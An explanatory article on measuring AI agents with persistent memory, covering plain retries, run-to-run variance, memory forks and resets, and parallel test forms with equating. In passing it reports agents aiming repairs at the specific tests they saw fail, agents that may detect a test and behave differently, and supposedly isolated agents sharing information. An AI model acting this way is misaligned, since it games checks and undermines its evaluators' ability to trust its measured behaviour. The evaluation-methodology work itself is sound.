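An agent can fail a task and later pass it without having learned anything. A plain retry, a second attempt with no memory of the first, measures how often this happens.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* used 75 real Python bugs to measure how remembering a failed attempt affects a retry. The model gpt-5.4-mini made six independent first attempts at each bug, and 181 of the 449 usable attempts failed. For each failure, the researchers restored the original code and ran five retries, one plain and four that each gave the agent a different record of the failed attempt.

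| What the agent received | Failures repaired | Difference from plain retry, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 29.8% | |
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | +9.4 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | +7.2 |
| Extracted error messages and test results | 35.4% | +5.5 |
| Lesson plus extracted results | 39.8% | +9.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An agent with the best form of memory repaired almost 40% of its earlier failures, but plain retries without memory achieved three quarters of that success rate. Without the plain retries for comparison, the researchers could have reported only the first figure.

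Retesting only the tasks an agent failed exaggerates its gains, because some failures become passes by chance while the earlier passes are never rechecked. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, whatever its memory contains. It passes about 50 on the first attempt. If the tester repeats only the 50 failures, about 25 become passes, and the total rises to about 75, though the agent has not improved. If the tester repeats all 100 tasks, about 25 earlier passes also become failures, and the score stays near 50.

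The Python data show how large this error can be. The agent passed 268 of 449 first attempts (59.7%). Plain retries, with no memory of earlier attempts, then repaired 54 of the 181 failures. Counting those as passes would raise the total to 322 (71.7%), an apparent gain of 12 percentage points.

For these reasons, Song and colleagues argue that methods for learning from experience should have to beat direct retries with comparable budgets, feedback and success criteria. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much retries can add on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An agent based on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

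A retry with memory may also differ from a plain retry in ways other than memory. In the Python study, the agents with memory also read a notice that the previous attempt had failed. In a follow-up, the notice alone changed the repair rate by +3.2 points for gpt-5.4-mini and by −7.1 points for the larger gpt-5.4, and neither change was significant. With the transcript, gpt-5.4-mini repaired 12.2 points more failures than with the notice alone. This difference was significant, but this part of the follow-up stopped early and covered only 156 of the 181 failures. So the transcript may well help, and the notice alone is an unlikely explanation.

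Some of the apparent repairs also broke something else. The researchers ran each project's full set of tests, including those unrelated to the original bug. Of the repairs made with the transcript, 11 of 71 failed other tests that the correct fix passes, compared with 3 of 54 repairs from plain retries. Counting only repairs that passed everything reduced the transcript's advantage from 9.4 points to 5.0. One possible explanation is that seeing how an attempt failed particular tests leads the agent to aim at those tests. A bookkeeping agent could likewise learn what a grader checks without producing better accounts.

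### How much identical agents differ

Forks start out identical but then diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Results still varied when the models were set to always choose the most likely next token, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change which token is most likely. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies.

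Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran the same coding agent twice on 48 tasks. The agent was based on the model Gemma 4 31B and had no memory feature. It solved 25 tasks the first time and 28 the second, a difference of 6.3 percentage points with no change to the agent. Six failures became passes and three passes became failures, so the result changed on 9 tasks.

The number of changed results gives a quick estimate of the uncertainty. When there is no real effect, the standard error of the difference between two runs is roughly the square root of the number of changed results, divided by the number of tasks:

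√9 / 48 = 0.063, or 6.3 points

A real effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 18 points here, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's results change as often, on about 19 of its 100 tasks. The standard error is then √19/100, or 4.4 points, and the company could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. The agent's rise from 50 to 62 would be unlikely to come from chance. But a 5-point difference between one tested agent and one untested twin would be little more than one standard error.

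Renor's main experiment shows that testing on too few tasks can produce an apparent gain that disappears when more are added. The experiment tested a reminder that repeated the agent's latest finding after the software had shortened its conversation, so it concerned memory within a task rather than between tasks. On the first 48 tasks, the agent's success rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with the reminder than without it. On 50 new tasks, it was 10.0 points lower. Over all 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without.

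The Python study's early results were also misleading. After 46 of the 75 bugs, the transcript's advantage over a plain retry was 18.6 points and looked highly significant (p = 0.007). On the remaining 29 bugs, the transcript did 5.9 points worse than a plain retry, and the final estimate was a nonsignificant gain of 9.4 points. A tester who checks results along the way and stops when they look convincing will tend to report effects that are too large.

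Another common mistake, which Campbell and Stanley found in much of the educational research of their time, is to check each group's gain for statistical significance separately. Suppose tested forks gain 6 points, just above the threshold for significance, and untested forks gain 5, just below it. The tester has to compare the two gains directly before concluding that the earlier test made a difference.

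### Clustering and the number of runs

Running each task more often reduces some of the uncertainty, but results from the same task tend to be alike. In the Python study, 63 of the 181 failures stayed unrepaired in all five retries, and 17 were repaired every time. The intraclass correlation was 0.40, where 0 means that results from the same failure are no more alike than chance and 1 means that they are identical.

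A standard formula shows what this does to the sample size. With m runs of each task and an intraclass correlation ρ, the number of independent results to which the data are equivalent is:

effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the bookkeeping company ran 100 tasks ten times each and ρ were 0.40, its 1,000 results would carry about as much information as 217 independent results (1,000/4.6). This applies when the company is estimating how well the agent handles bookkeeping tasks in general. If it only compares two groups of forks on the same 100 tasks, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out and repeated runs are more useful. Even then, an effect found on 100 tasks may depend on which tasks were chosen.

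The Python study had 52 tasks with failures. The researchers calculated that a new experiment would need 106 to 210 such tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gain. Because results cluster by task, they recommend adding tasks rather than retrying the same failures more times.

If an agent has persistent memory, the tester must also repeat the period in which it builds that memory, because early luck can shape what it saves. By testing one June snapshot 50 times, the company would learn a lot about that snapshot but little about the average effect of the January test. To measure that effect, it would have to run several forks separately through the January test and the work that follows.

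*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimated how many such independent runs researchers need to compare methods for agents that improve themselves through experience. The table gives the number of runs needed per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of each size. The three sizes are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the differences between methods that nine earlier papers reported.

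| True difference | SpreadsheetBench | OfficeQA | ALFWorld | Terminal-Bench v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 33 | 75 | 152 | 181 |
| 3.4 points | 5 | 10 | 19 | 23 |
| 6.6 points | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Experiments on agents that do not improve themselves can require just as many runs. In an experiment with coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model. Telling different agents apart on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

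The same reasoning gives a rough size for the invented four-group experiment. Let s be the standard deviation of final scores among forks in the same group, and d the effect the company wants to detect. For a difference between two groups, the number of forks per group is about:

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

If s is 3 points, detecting the 5 points of transferable carry-over requires about 6 forks per group. The estimates of the 7 item-specific points and the 3-point interaction each depend on four average scores instead of two, which doubles the number of forks needed per group for an effect of a given size. Because the item-specific effect is larger, about 6 forks per group are still enough to detect it, but the interaction requires 32. That makes 128 forks across four groups, and half of them would have to complete the full five months of work.

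## Testing copies with read-only or discarded memory

Testers can use forks to measure how an earlier test affected an agent, or to keep a test from affecting the agent at all. If the bookkeeping company had given the January test to a fork and then deleted the fork, the original agent would have had no record of the 100 tasks. In June, the company could have given the same tasks to a new fork, and notes from January could not have changed the score. The company would have had to use forks from the first test, because once an agent has taken a test with its own memory switched on, every later fork inherits what the test left in that memory.

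### Making and deleting a fork

For the bookkeeping agent, the procedure would be:

1. Pause the agent between jobs and save a snapshot of its memory state. Calculate a hash of the saved files, which is a short string that changes if anything in them changes.
2. Start a fork from the snapshot, with test accounts in place of the agent's real email, bank and ledger accounts.
3. Run the test on the fork.
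4. Copy the scores and transcripts to a place that neither the fork nor the original agent can read.
5. Delete the fork and everything it created, including any further snapshots.
6. Calculate the hash of the original agent's memory again, and compare it with the first one before the agent resumes work.

If the agent has to keep working during the test, the company can instead check that every new entry in the agent's memory comes from a real job.

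The snapshot has to include everything that stores the agent's experience, which may be in several places. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, snapshots of a memory system named A-MEM include its notes and the database it searches, but not the agent's workspace. Each A-MEM note also records how many times the system has retrieved it. If a system updates such counts whenever it reads a note, reading changes the memory.

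Copying only files can miss what running programs hold in working memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, a coding agent that loses this content because its environment has to stop and restart to create a fork. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the cloud service E2B avoids this loss by briefly pausing the agent's environment and saving both the files and the running programs. It can then start several copies from one snapshot. E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, so a snapshot of a tested fork can remain after the fork is gone.

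Some tools for undoing an agent's mistakes are unsuitable for testing. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can return an agent's files, programs and outside services to an earlier state. The system then gives the agent information about what it tried last time and how that turned out. This helps an agent at work, but in a test it would give the agent the information the tester wanted to remove.

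### Full reset, read-only snapshot or writable fork

Testers can handle memory during the test in three ways.

| Version | Memory at the start of each item | Writing during an item | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The saved state, restored every time | Allowed, but lost after the item | Performance on single tasks from that state |
| Read-only snapshot | The saved state, which never changes | Blocked | Use of what the agent has already stored |
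| Writable fork | Whatever the earlier items left | Allowed, and kept until the test ends | Performance over a series of tasks, including learning along the way |

A full reset can restore the agent's memory as it was in June or, for a cold start, an empty memory. Resetting before each of 100 items doesn't have to take long. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can restore an agent's environment within milliseconds if it still has a frozen copy of the running program.

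The choice of version can change the score a lot. Going by Suzgun and colleagues' results for the Game of 24, GPT-4o would score about 19% with a full reset to empty memory and about 93% with a writable fork. It would probably also score above 90%, starting from the first puzzle, with a read-only snapshot taken after it had saved its program.

A test whose items build on one another needs a writable fork. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has to set up account codes for a new client in the first item, enter invoices under those codes in the second, and close the month in the third. With a read-only snapshot or a reset after each item, the agent would reach the third item without remembering which codes it had chosen. If only these three items depend on each other, the company can treat them as one long item and reset the memory afterwards.

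The order of items also matters in a writable fork. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) warns that when one task has influenced another, an agent may see the influenced task first. In the bookkeeping test, a year-end report might contain the corrected total from task 17. If the agent sees the report first, it can copy the answer when it gets to task 17.

Later results from a writable fork can also depend on earlier ones. Casheekar and Tangirala argue in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) that if persistence is part of the task, the tester should analyse the connected series as one unit. Ten writable forks that each complete 100 items therefore provide ten independent series, not 1,000 independent results.

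### Fixed probes and growing memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used read-only snapshots to test whether agents behave less safely as their memory grows. The agents were office assistants that answer emails and handle records. For example, an assistant with a long memory may include one patient's details in a reply to another patient, even though nobody is trying to trick it.

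The researchers first show that watching an agent at work isn't enough. They had an agent process 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, and counted its unsafe replies. The cumulative count rose, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, so the rise alone doesn't show that accumulated memory was the cause.

Part of the explanation is that a cumulative count rises even if the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate. As Enron headed for collapse, its employees also wrote more emails on increasingly sensitive subjects, which gave both agents more opportunities to reply unsafely.

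The agents with memory produced more unsafe replies than the one without, which suggests that memory did some harm. But even if the gap widened on later emails, that would not show that a larger memory is more dangerous, because any old note might do more damage on those emails. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent might make more errors in June than in January because tax season brought harder accounts.

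To separate the two, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test inputs fixed and changed only the amount of experience in memory. For each of eight memory designs, they:

- emptied the memory and replayed the first part of a stream of emails and other office work, stopping after every further 200 interactions;
- gave the agent the same 40 test inputs, or probes, at each stop, with memory in read-only mode;
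- ran each probe again on the same model with the same settings but no memory.

They counted a violation as caused by memory only if it met three conditions. A judge, which was another language model, had to find the reply with memory unsafe and the reply without memory safe. The unsafe content also had to be traceable to something the agent had retrieved. The rate after ℓ interactions is then:

q(ℓ) = probes with a violation caused by memory / all probes

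If 12 of the 40 probes meet the conditions, q(ℓ) is 0.30.

The probes never entered memory, so the researchers could use the same ones at every stop without earlier tests affecting later ones through memory. The runs without memory receive the same input every time, so if their results drift by more than chance, something other than memory has changed.

In two artificial workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the rate rose to between about 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search widely through old records. It stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that keeps only recent material. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but followed the same trend. Shuffling the order of past interactions mostly preserved the rise, so the researchers attribute it mainly to the accumulated content.

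These rates overstate how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. The researchers chose the harder probes from inputs that had led at least one design to a violation in a pilot run. They report lower rates on randomly chosen probes, but the same upward trend. The judge was also too strict. A human annotator checked 161 of the cases it attributed to memory and agreed with only 81.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors can't explain the trend, because the errors don't depend on how much the agent has stored. This is plausible for most of the errors, but less so for one type. The judge sometimes mistook a person's own data for someone else's, and a fuller memory may give it more chances to do so. A second experiment, which needed no judge, provides stronger support. The researchers planted fake credentials in the files of coding agents and searched the agents' output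 for them. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed the credentials more often as routine notes filled their memory.

The bookkeeping company could use the same procedure with test items as probes, but it would need to measure the net change in score. The rate q(ℓ) counts only the cases where memory did harm. If memory turned six passes into failures and six failures into passes, q(ℓ) would include the six new failures even though the score had not changed. The company should instead calculate S(F, Mₗ) − S(F, ∅), where Mₗ is the memory after ℓ jobs and ∅ is an empty memory. As with test reactivity, it should average each score over several runs.

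The company should also copy its working agent along with its stored memory, instead of replaying old jobs into an empty memory. Two replays of the same jobs can produce different notes, so a replayed memory might differ from what the working agent has stored.

The correct answer to a test question can change between tests. Zhu and colleagues also asked agents the same questions at successive points in their use, but updated the answer key when facts had been revised. If a client changes its payment terms in April, an agent that gives the January answer in June is wrong.

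### Frozen stores in agent-memory-bench

A second way to keep memory fixed is to build one store of experience and lock it before the first test. agent-memory-bench's *Method* describes this approach for comparing memory products for coding agents. Each product processes the same 4,900 documents, verified by a hash, which include transcripts of real agent sessions with their mistakes and dead ends. The software then withholds all tools for writing to memory, because an agent that solved a task could otherwise save the solution where the next run would find it.

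Each task begins in a fresh environment that contains the code but no solutions or test data. The agent has to use information from the memory store, such as a rule about time zones that the project adopted months earlier. For every task, the benchmark's developers also write a plausible solution that ignores this information and check that it fails. If it passed, agents could solve the task without memory.

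The benchmark includes an agent with no memory and another that receives text of similar length and style but with no useful information. If the irrelevant text also raises the score, part of a product's apparent benefit may come from more text in the input. The bookkeeping company could add a similar control to find out whether the content of its agent's notes matters.

The developers also check that each memory product was connected during the test, because no searches are recorded either when a product fails to start or when an agent chooses not to search its memory. They discard sessions that fail this check. Only agents with a memory product can fail it, so discarding those sessions could make the products look better. The developers therefore publish a second result that includes all complete sessions. A fork can fail in the same way if its software looks for the memory in the wrong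 folder, and the company would then record a cold start as a warm one.

### How isolation fails

A fork can affect later tests even after its notes are deleted if it left traces elsewhere. For example, it might leave a file in a shared workspace, such as a spreadsheet with the corrected total for task 17. Logs and caches can preserve the same information less visibly, as the git history did for Claude. Anthropic also warns that if earlier runs use up a shared resource, several later runs may fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

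Outside services are harder to reset because the tester doesn't control them. Guo and colleagues compared existing systems for saving an agent's environment and found that systems for isolated environments restore local files and programs but not remote services. If the bookkeeping agent changes an online ledger and writes a report about it, restoring the environment removes the report but leaves the ledger changed. The next fork then starts with the same memory but a different ledger.

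Casheekar and Tangirala show that a reset can fail because of timing. They replayed fixed actions without a language model, so that nothing else could vary. The first run in each pair sent a service a request to change a value, sometimes after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run started with fresh task data but used the same service. The first run changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, including every pair with a delay. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the software waited for the change to finish before restoring the value and checking it. The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such leaks happen in real tests.

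They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. Eight clearly described how testers reset data between runs or deliberately kept it, but only three gave clear evidence that the runs were separate.

An agent with internet access can create new ways for one run to affect later ones. Scientific American reported that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. A tester who deletes a copy that had internet access also has to close its accounts and cancel its passwords.

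Agents may share a memory. If ten bookkeeping agents write to one team notebook, copying one agent does not copy the notebook, so the copy's notes on the test may reach the other nine. Agents may also find unplanned ways to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared information with one another.

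Testers who forgot to make a fork may try to delete the test from memory afterwards. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues show why this can fail. They inserted random codes into earlier conversations, which a system stored along with summaries of their key facts. After deleting a code, they asked the agent for it in several ways. Because the codes were random, the agent was very unlikely to guess them or know them from training.

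The table shows how often the agents still revealed a code, in a test with 50 conversation histories.

| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original record only | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the record and the summary | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no measurable difference. The rate was only 20% before the deletion because most summaries had left out the code, but the code survived in the summaries that included it. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned record, removing the code from the summary, and replacing the code with a marker all worked equally well.

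These methods succeeded completely when Chen and colleagues searched for exact codes, which are easy to find and replace, but they may not do as well with test content. As with skill libraries, a search for an exact answer would miss a general lesson drawn from task 17. Deleting the whole fork avoids this problem because it also deletes every summary and rule from the test.

A tester cannot remove a test from a model's weights by changing or deleting a fork. If a developer trains a new model on usage logs that include the test, every agent on that model may benefit, including agents that never took the test. Comparing tested and untested forks would not reveal this or other training-data contamination. Published solutions can also reach training data, so the US standards agency NIST suggests that developers consider sharing them only on request. To keep its own test sessions out of training,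 the bookkeeping company would need an agreement with the model's provider.

### The cost to realism

An agent that can't write to memory differs slightly from the agent in use. Anthropic recommends that an agent work in roughly the same way during a test as in production. The bookkeeping agent may normally save a list of unmatched payments halfway through a long job and consult it later. In read-only mode, it must work without the list, and it may waste time trying to save it. It may also infer from the blocked tool that it is being tested and behave differently.

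A read-only test also doesn't measure how well an agent saves new information. According to its developers, agent-memory-bench uses a frozen store that measures retrieval and gives no credit for what an agent would learn and save while working. An agent that takes excellent notes could therefore score the same as one that takes poor notes, if both search an existing store equally well.

The company can measure some of this effect by giving the same items to read-only forks and to forks whose memory is fully reset after each item. Both start every item with the same memory, so a difference in their average scores would come from the ability to write during an item or from the agent's reaction to losing that ability. If the read-only forks averaged 54 and the reset forks 58, read-only scores would understate the agent's ability on these tasks by about 4 points.

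A full reset or a writable fork keeps note-taking realistic, but the test accounts may still differ from real ones. For example, a question about a missing receipt might get an answer from a real client but none from a test account. Deleting the fork also throws away anything useful it learned. If the agent found a better way to reconcile ledgers during the January test, it would have to find it again on the job. The company could instead let the original agent learn from separate practice tasks and count those as part of its work history.

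## Held-out parallel forms of a test

A company can't always test a copy of its agent. The provider may keep the agent's memory on its own servers and offer no way to duplicate it, or someone may already have run the January test on the working agent. The company can still give the agent different items in June, so its notes on the January items will help it less. The company has to keep this new form away from the agent until then. It also has to measure the difference in difficulty between the two forms, since the new items may be easier or harder.

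### What makes two forms parallel

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, splits a score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T, the true score, is the average the same test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test, and E is the error on one occasion. For people this average is hypothetical, because they learn from repeating the test. A tester can estimate it for an agent by restoring the same snapshot before each run and averaging the scores.

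Two forms are parallel if every test taker has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, also lists equal reliability, which follows from these two conditions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers.

Parallel forms must give each agent the same true score on both forms. If one agent averages 50 on form A and 44 on form B, while another averages 44 on A and 50 on B, the forms look equally hard on average but are not parallel. They probably require different skills.

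Equal error variance means that scores on the two forms vary equally from run to run. Suppose form A has 100 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, its score varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. Form B has 50 tasks that the agent always passes and 50 that it always fails, so it scores exactly 50 on every run. The agent's true score is 50 on both forms, but a rise to 55 could easily be luck on form A, while on form B it would be clear evidence of a change.

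Test conditions also have to match. For people, Moses lists instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids. For agents, the list would include tools and step limits. In July 2026, *SWE Atlas*, Scale Labs' set of tests for coding agents, raised its limit from 250 to 500 steps for newer models. Scores under the two limits are not comparable, even on the same items.

### Three ways to build a second form

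The easiest way to make a parallel form is to keep each task and replace its names and numbers, much as SEA-Eval's variants changed details such as file names. This makes a stored answer useless, but an agent that remembers that task 17 contains a duplicate invoice keeps its advantage, just as people keep most of their practice gains when only surface features change.

The company can also change what the task requires while testing the same skill. In the new task 17, the agent might have to total only the invoices more than 60 days overdue, from a ledger in which someone has entered a refund as an invoice. The agent still has to check the entries before adding them up, but a saved program that removes duplicates and totals everything unpaid will fail. An agent that relies on that program may do worse than one with no notes.

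The most thorough method is to write new tasks to a shared specification. The specification might list 30 invoice tasks, 40 reconciliations and 30 month-end reports, with set ledger lengths and kinds of error. The writers should not look at the old tasks, or they may reproduce the same traps. If the company writes both forms at once, it can assign the tasks to them at random. According to Moses, the developers of the Army Alpha, an American intelligence test from the First World War, did this to prevent cheating and make the forms about equally hard. They then checked the difficulty on real test takers.

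The table shows how four notes from the January test might affect the agent on each kind of form. In the last column, the new task uses a payroll ledger that lists one employee's hours in the wrong month.

| What the agent stored | New names and numbers | Changed requirements | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is 4,310" | No help | No help | No help |
| "The ledger in this task has a duplicate" | Helps | May mislead | No help |
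| "Look for duplicates before adding" | Helps | Little help | Little help |
| "Check every entry against its source before adding" | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The last note stays useful under all three methods, as it should, because the agent can also use it on a customer's ledger. Whether the notes in the middle rows count as item-specific depends on the method. If the company estimates item-specific carry-over as R(old form) − R(new form), the note about this task's duplicate counts as transferable when the new form changes only the names and numbers, but as item-specific when the new form uses a new task. An estimate of carry-over therefore means little unless the tester also explains how they made the new form.

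Removing more carry-over usually makes it harder to match the difficulty of the two forms. A ledger with new numbers is likely to be about as hard as the old one, but a new payroll task could be much harder or easier than the invoice task it replaces.

### Adjusting for unequal difficulty

Equating adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between forms so that testers can use the scores interchangeably. Kolen (1988) points out in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* that equating cannot correct for differences in content. Adjusting the scores on a test of tax law won't make them a measure of skill with invoices.

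In the random-groups design, the tester randomly gives each person either form A or form B. If the groups are large, their average ability is about the same, so a difference in their average scores reflects a difference in the forms' difficulty. Each person takes only one form, which avoids practice effects. An agent without persistent memory can take both forms as often as the tester likes, because every run starts from the same state.

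Suppose the bookkeeping company uses such an agent as a reference. Over many runs it averages 50% on form A and 44% on form B, so B is 6 points harder for it. The agent under study scored 50% on A in January and scores 53% on B in June, a raw gain of 3 points. The simplest method, mean equating, converts its June score to form A's scale:

53 − 44 + 50 = 59

The adjusted gain is 59 − 50 = 9 points. It excludes gains from remembering answers to the January items, but it still combines growth on the job with carry-over from the earlier test that transfers to new items. Only a comparison with untested agents can separate the two.

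The reference agent's scores also vary by chance. With one run on each form of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 7 points, which is more than the adjustment. With 20 runs on each form, it is at most 1.6 points. The company should also run both forms at about the same time. If it ran A in January and B in June, an update to the reference agent's model in between would look like a difference between the forms.

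Mean equating assumes that one form is harder by the same amount at every level of ability. Linear equating drops this assumption by also matching the standard deviations. In Kolen's example, form 1 has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 9, and form 2 has a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 10. A score of 87 on form 2 converts to 81 on form 1, which is 6 points lower, while 67 converts to 63, which is 4 points lower. More flexible methods match the whole distribution of scores but need more test takers. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques using data from 1,000 real examinations, because experts disagree about which work best under which conditions. A company with a handful of reference agents has too little data for most of these techniques.

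### Shared items and agents that remember them

Sometimes different groups take the two forms, and nobody knows whether the groups are equally able. In the common-item design, the forms share some items, which show how the groups differ. In Kolen's example, one group averages 72 on a 100-item form and another averages 77 on a second form. On the 20 shared items, the first group gets 65% right and the second 75%. The second group is 10 percentage points better on the shared items but only 5 points better overall, which suggests that its form was about 5 points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification, and real methods rest on stronger statistical assumptions.

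The shared items should be a small version of the whole test, with the same mix of content. Moses gives the traditional minimum as 20 items or 20% of the test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also recommends shared items for AI benchmarks. It notes that ability scores from two versions of Hugging Face's public language model leaderboard are not comparable, although some tasks appear in both and could be used to link the scores.

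This design can go badly wrong when an agent remembers its tests. Suppose forms A and B each have 100 items and are equally hard, 20 items appear on both, and the bookkeeping agent hasn't improved since it scored 50 on form A. It still passes 50% of the 80 new items on form B, but its stored answers raise its pass rate on the 20 old items from 50% to 80%, so its total is 56. By the reasoning in Kolen's example, a tester would conclude that the agent had improved by 30 points and that form B was 24 points harder than form A.

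If the agent under study has seen the shared items, its results must therefore not be used to link the forms. The link should come from reference agents without memory. Testing programmes for people have a milder version of this problem, and Moses mentions excluding repeat test-takers from the data used for equating.

### When a form is harder for one agent than for another

The 9-point gain is correct only if form B is 6 points harder for the bookkeeping agent, as it is for the reference agent. Suppose form B contains more scanned invoices, which the reference agent reads badly and the bookkeeping agent reads well. The two forms may then be equally hard for the bookkeeping agent, in which case its real gain is 3 points and the adjustment wrongly added the other 6. If the scans instead lower its score twice as much as the reference agent's, the real gain is 15 points. Both cases violate what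 psychologists call population invariance, the condition that the adjustment should be the same whichever group of test takers it comes from.

Testing several reference agents can show whether the difference in difficulty between the forms varies by agent. If form B is harder by 5, 6 and 7 points for three of them, an adjustment of 6 points is reasonable. If the differences are 0, 6 and 12, the average is still 6, but the bookkeeping agent's gain could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points. The company should then look for the tasks that cause the disagreement and replace them, or report the range.

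*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale, linking sets of benchmark items through models that have answered all of them, which people can rarely do with so many items. But a few models are too few to describe the relationship between two tests in detail. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined six AI systems with scores on both MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a revision with different items and answer options. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on the mathematical scale. Under strong assumptions, detecting a 10% departure in such a relationship would require about 23 to 31 systems with scores on both tests.

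The bookkeeping company only needs to know how the forms differ in difficulty for agents like its own. The best single reference is probably the same model with the same tools and an empty memory, because it likely shares many of the working agent's weaknesses. Even this reference can mislead if five months of notes have made one kind of task much easier for the working agent.

If the company has several working agents, it can measure the difference between forms A and B directly on them by counterbalancing the order. It randomly assigns half the agents to take A in January and B in June, and the other half to take B first.

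| Order | January | June | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| B, then A | 44 | 59 | 15 |

The harder form comes second in the top row, which lowers the measured gain by 6 points, and first in the bottom row, which raises it by 6. The average gain is 9 points, and half the difference between the two gains, (15 − 3)/2, gives the 6-point difference in difficulty. These calculations work only if taking A helps with B as much as taking B helps with A. If an agent learns a check from A that it wouldn't learn from B, they no longer fully separate the gain from the difference in difficulty.

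In 1974, the US Civil Service Commission gave applicants for government jobs sections from two forms of a test, and they scored higher on the form they took second. Either they had improved with practice or the first form was harder. Wing (1980), in *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items*, compared these applicants with later ones who took the forms in the opposite order, using data from 66,303 people in all. On the reasoning and number sections, people did better on whichever form came second, typically by a point or two out of 30. The largest gains came on items built on specific rules, such as continuing a series of letters. The second form's items were new to everyone, so people had probably learned something about the method or about pacing themselves.

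### What altered coding tasks reveal

The clearest recent evidence that AI agents can depend on familiar tasks comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and kept them out of the public projects they concern, to make them less likely to appear in training data. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo then built MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updating the solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase file names.

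In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the tasks with the same software (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*). Kimi-K3.1-Pro passed 83.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the modified ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% and 62.5%, respectively.

These results concern exposure in training, not persistent memory, so a cold start would not remove the effect.

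It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from familiarity, because the modified tasks may be harder. Equating the two versions would require a reference model known to be unfamiliar with the originals, and the comparison has none. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were such a model, its fall of 13.3 points would measure the added difficulty, and only the remaining 2.5 points of Kimi's 15.8-point fall would need another explanation. If the two versions were equally hard, familiarity could account for all 15.8 points. Zheng, Lin and colleagues report an average drop of 31.2% when they varied the reasoning that coding tasks require, but that drop could also reflect familiarity, added difficulty or both.

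Other results from Qin and colleagues are harder to explain by difficulty. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When they prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the task's instructions, it gave four vocal ranges that appear in the hidden tests but nowhere in the task. They also cite an audit in which Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rule.

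An agent could make the same mistake with a rule from its notes. If the January test required totals without tax and form B requires them with tax, an agent that relies on its notes will fail tasks that an untested agent might pass. R(form B) would then be negative, even though the agent has lost no bookkeeping skill. Testers should include such reversals when they want to know how well the agent adapts, but keep them rare when they want to measure growth. Otherwise the score will also depend on how willing the agent is to follow new instructions over old notes.

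### Who may see a held-out form

A form stops being held out once the agent, its memory or its model's training data contains the items. Publishing the form makes this likely. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. Zheng and colleagues cite one of OpenAI's examples, in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced the task's text and correct solution.

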